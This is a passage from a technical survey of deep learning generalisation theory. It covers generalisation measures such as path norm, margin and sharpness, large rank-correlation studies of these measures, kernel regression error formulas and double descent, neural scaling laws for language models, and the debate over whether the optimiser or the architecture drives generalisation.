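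Part of the reported decline in effective dimension with network depth may come from a coarser resolution rather than simpler features, because the search chose a separate resolution for each network. In the 110-layer network, most layers have an effective dimension of zero, including the input layer, which holds the photographs themselves. Photographs vary in many directions, so a zero can only mean that none of this variation exceeds the chosen resolution.

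Li and Xu observed that the Riemannian dimension dropped during training, and they describe the optimiser as a primary driver of generalisation. Wilson holds that the optimiser's particular bias is unnecessary. The experiments do not show which view is right, because all the networks were trained with the same optimiser, stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Li and Xu prove that the complexity terms in their general bounds cannot be improved in the worst case. They add that no such result can hold for each network separately, since a network may have a gap of exactly zero while its complexity is positive.

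## Measures computed from a trained network

A quantity computed from a trained network can be far too large to serve as a bound on the generalisation gap and still rank networks in the right order. Researchers have therefore tested whether dozens of such quantities, called generalisation measures, rise and fall with the gap. A measure can depend on the weights, the training data and the course of training, but not on held-out examples, since the error could be measured directly on those. Engineers could use a reliable measure to compare networks without setting data aside, and theorists would know which property to explain.

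### Path norm, margin and sharpness

The path norm measures how strongly signals can pass through a network. To compute it, Zhang and Louis square every weight, feed in an input whose coordinates all equal 1, and add up the outputs:

$$C_{\text{path}}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i f_{w^2}(\mathbf 1)[i]}$$

Here $f_{w^2}$ is the network with squared weights and $[i]$ picks out its $i$-th output. Most image networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise. In such a network, the sum runs over every path from an input coordinate to an output, and each path contributes the product of the squared weights along it. If all these products are small, the output cannot change steeply with the input. The network is then limited to fairly smooth functions, and under classical theory we would expect a small gap.

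The margin of a training example is the network's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class:

$$\gamma(x,y)=f(x)[y]-\max_{j\neq y}f(x)[j]$$

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, take the 10th percentile of this value over the training set, because the minimum is too erratic, and use $1/\gamma$ as the measure. The idea comes from support vector machines, an older linear method that picks the separating plane farthest from the nearest training example. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) explains that a bound for this method depends on the width of the separation relative to the spread of the data, not on the number of input dimensions. A wide margin can therefore explain good generalisation when the VC dimension is far too large to do so. In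 a network, however, multiplying the last layer by ten also multiplies the margin by ten, so researchers often divide a norm by the margin to cancel the effect.

Sharpness describes how quickly the training loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. One version takes the worst move of length at most $\epsilon$:

$$\frac{\max_{\|\theta'-\theta\|\le\epsilon}\,[L(\theta')-L(\theta)]}{1+L(\theta)}\;\approx\;\frac{\epsilon^2\,\|\nabla^2L(\theta)\|}{2\,(1+L(\theta))}$$

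The Hessian $\nabla^2L$ is the table of second derivatives of the loss, and its norm is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. At a flat minimum, the weights can be imprecise without raising the loss much, which lowers a PAC-Bayes bound. Keskar and colleagues also found in experiments in 2017 that networks trained on large batches of examples ended in sharper minima and made more test errors than those trained on small batches.

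### One function, two sharpness values

Raw sharpness has a defect that shows up in a network with a single hidden unit and two weights, $f(x)=\theta_2\max(\theta_1x,0)$. Multiplying $\theta_1$ by ten makes the hidden unit's output ten times larger, and dividing $\theta_2$ by ten undoes the change. Suppose the only training example is $x=1$, $y=1$, with loss $\frac12(\theta_1\theta_2-1)^2$. Any two positive weights whose product is 1 fit it exactly, and the Hessian at such a point is

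$$\nabla^2L=\begin{pmatrix}\theta_2^2&1\\1&\theta_1^2\end{pmatrix}$$

The Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the steepest direction, equals $\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2$. This is 2 for the weights $(1,\,1)$ and 100.01 for $(10,\,0.1)$. Both networks compute $\max(x,0)$ and so make the same errors on any data, but the second minimum is about fifty times sharper. The path norm is 1 for both networks because the weights along the path multiply to 1.

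Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, prove that this trick can make almost any minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer arbitrarily sharp, and they extend it to deeper networks. Another definition of flatness, the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant, also fails because it makes all minima equally flat. In the example, that region follows the curve $\theta_1\theta_2=1$ out to infinity and has infinite area, and the same happens at every minimum.

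The argument shows that raw sharpness cannot determine the error, but it relies on networks rescaled by hand. Sharpness could still correlate with the error among networks that have not been altered after training, and only an experiment with many such networks can settle whether it does.

### Ranking 2,187 networks

Jiang and colleagues ran the first large experiment of this kind. They chose three values for each of seven training settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width) and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the $3^7=2{,}187$ combinations. They stopped training when the loss reached 0.01, because differences in the remaining loss would otherwise have helped predict how well each network generalised. With repetitions and a second dataset of house-number photographs, SVHN, they trained more than 10,000 networks and compared over 40 measures.

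They scored each measure $\mu$ by Kendall's rank correlation with the generalisation gap $g$. For $N$ networks this is

$$\tau=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{a\neq b}\operatorname{sign}(\mu_a-\mu_b)\,\operatorname{sign}(g_a-g_b)$$

$\tau$ ranges from −1, when the measure orders every pair wrongly, to 1, when it orders every pair correctly. A value of 0.4 means that 70% of pairs are in the right order. The table gives $\tau$ for networks that differ only in learning rate, only in depth or only in dropout, then for all pairs, and finally the average over the seven comparisons that vary a single setting.

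| Measure | Learning rate | Depth | Dropout | All pairs | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0 | −0.909 | 0 | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Bound from products of spectral norms | −0.665 | −0.908 | −0.762 | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Inverse margin | 0.234 | 0.758 | −0.593 | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Path norm | 0.049 | 0.934 | 0.270 | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness | 0.716 | 0.816 | −0.359 | 0.400 | 0.398 |
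| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.762 | 0.824 | 0.148 | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap plus noise of 2 points | 0.536 | 0.717 | 0.657 | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The spectral bound, which comes from a theorem, ranked more than three quarters of all pairs in the wrong order. The sharpness measures did best. They use the largest disturbance of the weights that keeps the training error below 10%. The better of the two measures scales the disturbance to the size of each weight, which should remove much of the rescaling problem. In single-setting comparisons it did slightly better than an oracle given every true gap to within about two percentage points, but over all pairs the oracle did much better.

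A measure can reach a fairly high $\tau$ by tracking depth alone. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure which orders networks correctly by depth and otherwise guesses at random would reach 0.362 over all pairs, almost as much as the path norm. Its average over the seven settings would be only 0.11, which is why they introduced that average. The path norm averages 0.311, but depth contributes the most to this, and the mean over the other six settings is 0.21. Sharpness fails on dropout instead, putting about 68% of pairs in the wrong order when the two networks differ only in that setting.

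### Failures that an average conceals

A measure can have a high average score across settings and still fail completely in some of them. Suppose a measure is always right about 95 kinds of change to a network and always wrong about five others. Its average rank correlation is 0.90, but it will mislead an engineer every time they make one of those five changes. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore proposed judging measures by their worst case instead of their average.

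The study varied learning rate, width, depth, training set size and dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN). Each comparison was between two configurations that differed in one setting, such as three layers against four. The study trained ten networks with different random seeds for each configuration, giving 100 pairs of networks per comparison, and discarded comparisons in which chance could explain the difference in error. For each of 24 measures, it recorded the share of pairs that the measure ranked in the wrong order, in 1.6 million evaluations altogether. Every measure ranked all the pairs wrongly in at least one comparison.

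The effect of training set size was the easiest to predict, although in small networks some measures built from weight norms rose with more data while the error fell. The effect of width was hard to judge because the networks were so overparameterised that only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons showed a difference larger than noise. Most measures failed to predict the effect of depth in most comparisons. One of the better measures, a PAC-Bayes version of flatness, did well when depth increased from three layers to four but failed completely when it increased from four to five.

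Judging a measure by a single failure among so many comparisons is harsh, and Dziugaite and colleagues accept that a useful theory may have a limited scope. On SVHN alone, some measures were reliable in 90% of comparisons. The result for depth on CIFAR-10 is more damaging, because no measure predicted the effect of depth much better than chance even on average, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found several that predicted it well on the same images. The two groups used different ranges of settings, most of the earlier networks used dropout, and the earlier study did not filter out noise. Evidently a measure can work very well on one group's networks and be useless on another's, so it fails the test of holding beyond the cases on which its author tried it. Even a perfect ranking of networks would not give their error rates unless someone had already measured the errors of comparable networks.

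*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a public competition that tested participants' measures on families of networks they had neither chosen nor seen. Participants submitted code that took a trained network and its training data and returned one number. The test networks were trained on pictures of flowers, pets, clothing and everyday objects. All of them fitted their training data almost perfectly, yet two with the same architecture could differ by up to 20 percentage points in test accuracy.

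The score was the mutual information between which network in a pair has the larger measure and which has the larger gap. The organisers computed it within groups of networks that shared certain settings, so a measure that tracked only depth scored zero among networks of equal depth. Mutual information ignores direction, so a measure that reliably ranks networks in the wrong order also scores well. This is why the spectral bound had the highest mutual information of the norm-based measures in the 2019 experiment.

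Sharpness, which had performed best in 2019, did not transfer well. One participant ran the organisers' sharpness baseline on the two public tasks and reported in a forum post, *explain the baseline behavior*, that it scored 0.104 on the SVHN networks and 0.005 on the CIFAR-10 networks, out of a maximum of 1. The winning team used the networks' internal representations instead, according to *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023). Later researchers who used the competition's networks found that accuracy on synthetic test images predicted generalisation very well. This is useful in practice, but the images serve as an ordinary test set, and the method doesn't connect the error to any property of the network.

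### An audit at constant test error

In an audit published in 2025 and since revised, Zhang and Louis tested whether a measure stays the same when the error does, rather than whether the two change together. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on FashionMNIST with between 100 and 50,000 examples and changed only the optimiser or the learning rate. The test error barely differed between the three settings below, but the path norm differed greatly. With stochastic gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, it started near $10^5$ and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, it was near $10^{-1}$ at the same learning rate and fluctuated with no clear trend. Reducing Adam's learning rate to 0.001 brought the path norm back to between $10^5$ and $10^6$, from where it fell by four orders of magnitude.

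The direction of the trend can also reverse when the training settings change. When Zhang and Louis replaced a growing share of the labels with wrong ones, the test error rose, as expected, but the path norm rose at one learning rate and fell at another. Even after the network had fitted every training image and training was effectively finished, the path norm kept rising under Adam and slowly declined under gradient descent. This is probably because larger outputs can still reduce the loss after the network predicts every label correctly, and Adam enlarges the outputs more.

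Those are extreme cases. To find out what is typical, Zhang and Louis took pairs of runs whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point and calculated

$$\operatorname{median}\,|\ln C_r-\ln C_s|$$

where $C_r$ and $C_s$ are the measure's values in the two runs. The figures below are medians over two datasets and three architectures, converted from logarithms into ratios.

| Measure | Typical ratio between runs with equal error |
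|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes, noise scaled to weight size | 1.09 |
| Inverse margin | 1.2 |
| PAC-Bayes, same noise for all weights | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Product of spectral norms | about $10^{28}$ |

A factor of three is much smaller than a factor of a million, though it rises to almost five for ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST. The top row shows that the table does not rank the measures by merit. The number of weights is perfectly stable because training cannot change it, but in 2019 it put networks of different depth in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order.

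A theorem in the same paper shows this without statistics. Many networks contain normalisation layers that cancel the overall scale of the weights, so that $f(c\,\theta)=f(\theta)$ for every $c>0$. When the weights are $c$ times larger, the gradient is $c$ times smaller, so a learning rate $c^2$ times larger produces the same relative step. Zhang and Louis prove that if the learning rate grows exponentially and the weight decay is adjusted to match, the network computes the same function at every step as in ordinary training, but with ever larger weights. For momentum 0.9, learning rate 0.1 and weight decay 0.0005, the weights can grow by 0.05% per step relative to ordinary training. After 20,000 steps they are 22,000 times larger, yet the network classifies every image the same way. On MNIST, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures grew by many orders of magnitude while the test error stayed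 flat.

The measure that many regard as the most reliable failed differently. It is a simplified PAC-Bayes bound,

$$C=\sqrt{\frac1n\left(\frac{\|w\|^2}{4\sigma^2}+\ln\frac n\delta+10\right)}$$

where $\|w\|$ is the size of the weights and $\sigma$ the amount of random noise they tolerate. Changes of optimiser shifted it only moderately. But for ResNet-50 it had nearly the same value on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 at every training set size, although the test errors were far apart and fell at different rates. An engineer who saw only this number couldn't tell handwritten digits from colour photographs.

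Defenders of such measures can answer that improved versions already deal with scale, and the small ratio for noise scaled to weight size supports them. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) defines a sharpness measure that is provably unaffected by the rescaling of layers, but notes that measures with this property can still differ in how well they track generalisation. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) reports that its measure has the strongest rank correlation with the generalisation gap of the measures it compares, and needs less computation than a test-set evaluation. In one example, an older sharpness measure ranked a network trained in the ordinary way above one trained to seek flat minima, and the directional version correctly reversed the order. These results are encouraging, but the evidence for sharpness in 2019 was also a strong overall rank correlation,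 and neither invariance nor correlation shows that a measure can tell easy data from hard data.

### Measuring functions instead of weights

Zhang and Louis suspect that the trouble lies in examining the weights at all, since very different weights can compute the same function. This is why they prefer the bound of Valle-Pérez and Louis. Let $P(S)$ be the marginal likelihood, the probability that a network with random weights fits the whole training set $S$. For two classes and a function $h$ drawn at random from those that fit the data,

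$$-\ln\big(1-\mathrm{err}_D(h)\big)<\frac{\ln\frac1{P(S)}+\ln n+\ln\frac1\delta+\ln\frac1{\delta'}}{n-1}$$

except with probability $\delta$ over the training set and $\delta'$ over the draw of $h$.

If the labels are considered one at a time, $P(S)$ is the product of the probabilities of getting each label right, given that the function already fits the earlier ones. Apart from the small terms, the bound is 1 minus the geometric mean of these probabilities. With 10,000 examples, and $\delta$ and $\delta'$ set to 0.05, a $P(S)$ of $e^{-1000}$ gives a geometric mean of about 90% and an error of at most 9.7%. Random labels cannot be guessed better than half the time, so $P(S)$ is around $2^{-10{,}000}$ and the bound is 50.1%, no better than guessing.

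Because the labels enter the calculation, the bound varies with the difficulty of the data. It rose smoothly as Zhang and Louis corrupted more labels. They also rearranged the pixels of MNIST images. Applying one fixed rearrangement to every image makes no difference to a fully connected network, whose architecture does not take into account which pixels are adjacent, and both the error (about 3%) and the bound (14.2%) stayed the same. Rearranging each image separately at random destroys the pattern, and the error rose to almost 50% and the bound to 53.2%. ResNet-50 does rely on neighbouring pixels, so even the fixed rearrangement raised its error from about 2% to about 5% and the bound from 10.1% to 17.0%.

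The bound is stable, but it takes no account of feature learning (the change in a network's internal representation during training) or any other effect of training. This is because the calculation replaces the network with a Gaussian process, which is the limit of an untrained network as its layers become infinitely wide. The bound is therefore the same for all the competition networks that shared an architecture and training set, even those whose accuracy differed by as much as 20 points because of the optimiser, learning rate or batch size.

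Zhang and Louis concede all this, including the objection that the bound may measure how well the Gaussian process would do rather than how well the trained network does. The difference hardly matters on the audit's small image datasets, where Gaussian processes and trained networks have similar errors. Zhang and Louis propose repeating the audit on tasks where learned features are essential. If the bound stopped tracking the error on such a task, but a measure of the trained weights that is unaffected by rescaling still tracked it, they would count that as evidence for examining the weights after all.

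## Solvable models and scaling laws

The Gaussian process in that bound belongs to a family of simplified models for which theorists can calculate the average test error. An average-case theory assumes one data distribution and gives the mean error over training sets drawn from it, whereas a bound must allow for the worst case. The result does not guarantee the test error for any single training set and can be too low or too high, but it estimates the error itself, so experiments can test it.

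### The error of kernel regression

The best understood of these models is kernel regression. A kernel $K(x,x')$ is a fixed measure of how similar two inputs are. The method predicts the output for a new input by combining the training outputs according to similarity:

$$\hat f(x)=k(x)^{\top}(K+rI)^{-1}y$$

Here $y$ is the list of training outputs, $K$ is the table of similarities between training inputs, and $k(x)$ is the list of similarities between $x$ and each training input. The ridge $r\ge0$ controls how closely the function follows the training data. At $r=0$ the function passes through every training point.

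Every kernel splits into components, $K(x,x')=\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i(x)\phi_i(x')$. The $\phi_i$ are fixed functions that are uncorrelated on the data distribution, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the weight of $\phi_i$ in the kernel. If the inputs lie on a circle, for example, the $\phi_i$ are waves, and common kernels have smaller eigenvalues for higher frequencies. The target function is a weighted sum of the same components, $f=\sum_i v_i\phi_i$. It is easy to learn when its large coefficients $v_i$ belong to components with large eigenvalues.

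Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, derive the error in a few steps. The learned coefficients depend linearly on the true ones. On average over training sets, the errors that mix one component with another cancel, and each learned coefficient equals the true one times a factor called its learnability:

$$\ell_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}$$

A component with learnability 1 is fully learned, and one with learnability 0 is missed altogether. The constant $\kappa$ is the same for all components. Its value follows from a conservation law: without a ridge, $n$ training examples fix the function in exactly $n$ directions, so the learnabilities add up to $n$. A ridge uses up part of this budget:

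$$n=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}+\frac r\kappa$$

More examples mean a smaller $\kappa$, which brings weaker components within reach. The last step adds the variation from one training set to the next and gives the mean squared test error:

$$\mathcal E=\mathcal E_0\Big(\sum_i(1-\ell_i)^2v_i^2+\sigma^2\Big),\qquad \mathcal E_0=\frac{n}{n-\sum_i\ell_i^2}$$

The sum is the part of the target that the method fails to learn, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the random noise in both the training and test labels. Fitting the noise multiplies the error by the factor $\mathcal E_0$, which is always above 1.

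A small case has two components with eigenvalues 9 and 1, a single training example, and no ridge or noise. The condition $\frac{9}{9+\kappa}+\frac{1}{1+\kappa}=1$ gives $\kappa=3$, so the learnabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, and $\mathcal E_0=1/(1-0.625)\approx2.67$. If the target is the first component, the error is $2.67\times0.25^2\approx0.17$. If it is the second, the error is $2.67\times0.75^2=1.5$. Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 1 in both cases, so training on the single example reduces the error for the first target but increases it for the second, because the method attributes signal from the weak component to the strong one.

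The conservation law is a theorem, and it is more informative than the no-free-lunch results. Every kernel has the same budget of $n$, so it can do well on some functions only by doing badly on others. For example, kernels that treat all directions of the input space alike do badly on parity, the task of telling whether a string of $d$ bits has an odd or even number of ones. Simon, Dickens and colleagues prove that the error of any such kernel is at least $(1-n/2^{d-1})^2$ when $d$ is odd. With 31 bits, the kernel therefore needs more than 500 million examples to get an error below 0.25.

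The derivation of the error formula replaces the components with independent Gaussian variables that have the same statistics. Experiments support this approximation, but it lacks a general proof. The formula's predictions agreed well with kernel regression and with trained networks that had four hidden layers of 500 units each, on artificial tasks and on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one experiment, the agreement held for widths down to 20 units.

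By the four tests for a predictive theory, this is the strongest result so far, although it requires knowledge that engineers rarely have. The formula needs the target's coefficients, which Simon, Dickens and colleagues estimated for the image tasks from a large labeled sample. Anyone with such a sample could measure the error directly. Other theorists have found estimators that use only the training data, and one group reported excellent agreement on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 using a kernel derived from a ResNet. However, that group predicted the error of kernel regression, not of the trained ResNet.

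### Double descent and harmless overfitting

In many experiments, test error falls as a model gains parameters, rises to a peak where the number of parameters roughly equals the number of training examples, then falls again. Researchers call this double descent. Classical statistics suggests only the first fall and the rise, but the formula reproduces the whole pattern.

Suppose there are 100 training examples and a target of total size $\sum_i v_i^2=1$, spread equally over ten components with eigenvalue 1. The labels contain noise of variance 0.1, so no method can get the error below 0.1. The model then gains components that are unrelated to the target and share a total eigenvalue of 0.9 equally. The ridge is vanishingly small throughout.

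| Components in the model | Noise factor $\mathcal E_0$ | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (half of the target) | 1.05 | 0.63 |
| 10 (the whole target) | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| 90 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 100 | infinite | infinite |
| 110 | 11.1 | 1.11 |
| 200 | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| 1,010 | 1.22 | 0.12 |
| 10,010 | 1.12 | 0.11 |

With 100 components, exactly one function passes through all 100 noisy labels, and it usually has huge coefficients. With 10,010 components, many functions do, and kernel regression gives one that spreads the noise over thousands of components, each of which contributes almost nothing at a new input. This model fits every noisy label exactly, yet its error is within 0.001 of the error of the model with only the ten right components, which theorists call benign overfitting.

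The formula shows that fitting noise does so little harm only when the components that matter to the target are few compared with $n$ and have eigenvalues far above $\kappa$. The rest of the budget must be spread over many more than $n$ weak components, so that $\sum_i\ell_i^2$ is small compared with $n$. The total eigenvalue of these weak components must not be too large either. If the 10,000 irrelevant components share a total eigenvalue of 90 instead of 0.9, $\mathcal E_0$ falls to 1.04, but $\kappa$ rises to 0.94. The ten useful components are then only about half learned, and the error is 0.35.

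A ridge penalty removes the peak. With 100 components and $r=0.45$, the error drops from infinity to 0.15. Double descent therefore results from requiring an exact fit with barely enough components, and is not a law about large models.

### Frozen and changing features

A real network becomes kernel regression if its weights hardly move during training. One can then replace the network by its linear approximation around the starting weights $\theta_0$:

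$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^{\top}(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The gradients of the network's output at the initial parameters $\theta_0$ act as fixed features. Gradient descent with small steps on the squared error then gives kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel, $K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^{\top}\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$.

Very wide networks can satisfy this condition. Suppose a network has $m$ hidden units and its output is the sum of their contributions divided by $\sqrt m$. If each unit's weights move by about $1/\sqrt m$ in a helpful direction, each unit changes the output by about $1/m$, and all of them together change it by about 1. With 10,000 units, each needs to move by only about 0.01. As the width goes to infinity, the network still learns the task, but its features stay as they were at the start of training, which theorists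 call the lazy regime.

Dividing the output by $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$ gives a different limit, called the rich regime. Each unit must move by an amount of order 1 to have the same effect, so the features change however wide the network is. Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference by repeating an experiment by Chizat and colleagues, in which a network of 200 units is trained to match one with three. With a small output multiplier, the 200 units turned until they clustered around the directions of the three. With a large multiplier, the loss still fell but the units barely moved.

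Kernel theory fails for networks in the rich regime, where it often overstates how many examples they need. If the target depends on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input, a network can find and focus on those directions. Theorists have proved that it then needs fewer examples than any kernel method in the comparison. Some of these networks can be solved exactly, such as two-layer networks with quadratic units and normally distributed inputs, but Simon and colleagues report that no unified framework has emerged from these solutions. Theorists also can't learn how error depends on network size from an infinitely wide network trained on a fixed dataset, so they have to let size and data grow together.

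### Power laws fitted to language models

Engineers who train language models mostly do without such derivations. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the losses and extend it to larger ones. The most common curve is the one that Hoffmann and colleagues used in 2022 for the Chinchilla models:

$$L(N,T)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha_N}}+\frac{B}{T^{\alpha_T}}$$

$N$ is the number of weights, and $T$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. $L$ is the average test loss per token. The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text. It is above zero because nobody can predict the next word with certainty.

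Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted this formula to the Chinchilla data and obtained $E=1.817$, $A=477.8$, $B=2143.6$, $\alpha_N=0.347$ and $\alpha_T=0.367$. For a model with a billion weights and 20 billion tokens, the formula gives $1.817+0.358+0.354=2.53$. With ten times as many of each, it gives 2.13. The average uncertainty about the next token therefore falls from the equivalent of 12.5 equally likely options to 8.4. Training requires computation roughly proportional to $N\times T$. According to the formula, the best $N$ grows as the 0.51 power of the available computation and the best $T$ as the 0.49 power, so weights and text should grow at about the same rate.

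A fitted curve of this kind meets three of the four tests, because it predicts a number in advance, uses measurable quantities and allows a margin of error. It meets the fourth only in part, because it often holds for models larger than those in the fit, but a new dataset or architecture requires new training runs. The formula does not explain why the trend should continue beyond the largest model measured, so the prediction is an extrapolation. The curve also predicts only the average loss on text like the training text.

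The fitted constants are less certain than their reported precision implies. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve in $T$ for each model size, the exponent $\alpha_T$ ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, and the mean squared error of the fit fell by a factor of about six. For six models of the Pythia series, omitting $E$, as some earlier studies had done, changed the exponent by almost a factor of two. The results also depend on whether $N$ includes the embedding weights, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. In Barkeshli and colleagues' own experiments with two-layer models, the best $N$ and $T$ grew with compute at nearly equal rates when those weights were included. Without them, $N$ grew as the 0.74 power of compute, close to the 0.73 that OpenAI researchers had reported in 2020, and $T$ as the 0.39 power.

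### Where the exponents come from

In kernel regression, a power law in the data produces a power law in the error. Suppose the kernel's eigenvalues fall off as a power of their index $i$, and the target's squared coefficients as $v_i^2\propto i^{-b}$, with $b>1$. With $n$ examples, the method learns roughly the first $n$ components. The remaining error is the sum of $v_i^2$ over $i>n$, which is proportional to $n^{-(b-1)}$ as long as the eigenvalues do not fall too slowly. Since word frequencies and many other statistics of language follow power laws, it seems plausible that the scaling laws of language models have a similar origin.

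Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether power-law scaling requires power laws in the data. They built a random network of 8,192 points and about 53,000 links, generated sequences by random walks along the links, and trained small language models to predict the next point. Neither the network nor the walks contain a power law, but the loss still followed one in both model size $N$ and amount of data $T$. The squared errors of the power-law fits were about 7 times smaller for $N$ and 24 times smaller for $T$ than those of the best exponential curves. On this task, even predicting from simple counts of the observed steps gives an excess loss that falls as $1/T$. Power laws in the data are therefore not the only possible cause, although beating an exponential over a limited range is not a very demanding test. As the training sequences became more like real language, the exponent for model size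 fell from about 1 to about 0.5, while the exponent for data hardly changed between sequences based on word-pair statistics and real text.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, go further and calculate the data exponent. They start from the fact that words far apart in a text are only weakly correlated. The correlation between tokens $s$ positions apart falls roughly as $s^{-\beta}$, and in a sample of $T$ tokens the random error of a measured correlation is about $T^{-1/2}$. A model can therefore only learn to use context up to the distance where the two are equal:

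$$s^{*}\propto T^{1/(2\beta)}$$

More context reduces the uncertainty about the next token, and the part that further context could still remove falls as $s^{-\gamma}$. Substituting $s^{*}$ gives

$$L(T)-E\propto T^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

For TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured $\gamma=0.325$ and $\beta=0.88$, which gives a predicted exponent of $0.325/1.76=0.185\pm0.013$. With this $\beta$, doubling the usable context should take about 3.4 times as much text. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was $0.141\pm0.025$. They trained models on increasing amounts of text, and the measured exponents agreed with both predictions within the uncertainties over most of the range tested. Rescaling by $\beta$ and $\gamma$ also brought the loss curves for different context lengths onto a single curve, which is less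 likely to happen by chance than a match in one exponent.

This comes closer to a prediction from first principles than any fitted curve, because no constant is adjusted to match the scaling law. It still needs a trained model, since counting cannot measure $\gamma$ over long contexts. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of a model trained on the largest dataset, and checked that other architectures gave consistent values. The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use the available context, which they expect to be false for shallow networks and kernels. Their tests reach contexts of a few tens of tokens, while current commercial models handle more than 100,000. The exponent describes how fast the loss falls, but calculating the loss itself also requires $E$ and the constant of proportionality.

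Cagnetta and colleagues describe their theory as the first to predict these exponents quantitatively for language models trained on natural text. Simon and colleagues count it as progress but maintain that no framework yet predicts exponents robustly from the data and architecture in realistic settings. Both statements are compatible with the evidence, which covers only the exponent for data and comes from two small datasets. Exponents can also depend on the training setup, which is a reason for caution. Barkeshli and colleagues found preliminary evidence that scaling weights and learning rates in a way designed to keep wide networks in the rich regime raised the exponent for model size from about 0.35 to 0.5.

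### Gradient descent or the architecture

A theory of trained networks has to include the optimiser if the optimiser supplies much of the inductive bias. In 2023, Chiang and colleagues tested whether it does with a method they called guess and check. They repeatedly drew all the weights at random and kept only the networks that classified every training example correctly. These networks generalised about as well as networks trained by gradient descent with a similar loss. They concluded that most weight settings that fit the data also generalise, so almost any method of finding one will work. This is the volume hypothesis, and Wilson's argument about the optimiser relies on experiments of this kind.

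Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the comparison. They trained 2,000 small image networks with gradient descent and 2,000 with guess and check to distinguish the digits 0 and 7, using 16 examples. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, gradient descent reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% and guess and check 82.8%. But those starting weights were unusually large. As soon as such a network fits the training data, its outputs are so large that the loss is close to zero, and gradient descent practically stops. With standard starting weights, gradient descent's accuracy rose to 96.3%. The scale of the weights does not affect guess and check, because it changes the size of a ReLU network's outputs but not the class the network predicts.

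The architecture still accounts for much of the success, since random networks that fit 16 images are far more accurate than the 50% expected by chance. *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes this to the tendency of random weights in an ordinary network to produce simple functions. The good results of guess and check disappeared with an architecture designed to lack this tendency. Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks. Greater width improved the results of gradient descent but not those of guess and check, so they attribute that benefit to the optimiser. Greater depth worsened both to a similar degree, which suggests that the architecture is responsible.

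*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved that width and depth can have opposite effects on guess and check. The task is to recover a table of numbers from fewer measurements than it has entries, such as a $5\times5$ table from 15 measurements. This is possible only because the true table has low rank, which in the simplest case means that all its rows are multiples of one another. The network represents the table as a product of weight matrices.

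As the width grows, the entries of a random product become independent bell-curve variables. Fitting the 15 measurements then gives no information about the rest of the table, so guess and check does no better than drawing one network at random and ignoring the data. Gradient descent from small starting weights provably recovers the table in a two-layer version of the task. As the depth grows, a product of many random matrices comes close to rank one. If the true table also has rank one, guess and check's probability of success approaches 1. Depth helps here because random deep products are biased towards rank one, which happens to match the target, so the result does not contradict the harm that Peleg and Hein saw on images. Both theorems have narrow conditions. The width theorem excludes ReLU units and holds for a fixed tolerance on the training loss, and the depth theorem requires a network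 without any nonlinear units.

The amount of data may explain part of the remaining disagreement. Guess and check becomes too slow beyond a few dozen examples, and Peleg and Hein used at most 32. Yang and colleagues, who estimated volumes indirectly on larger datasets, mostly found that typical networks that fit the training data generalised as well as carefully trained ones or better. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) examined the range in between, with 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and FashionMNIST. They restricted every weight to $+1$ or $-1$, which gives a network with 75,958 weights $2^{75{,}958}$ possible settings. They then estimated how many of these settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy. Their algorithm flips a few weights at a time and increasingly avoids accuracy combinations it has visited often, which drives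 it towards rare ones. The strength of the avoidance shows how common each combination is.

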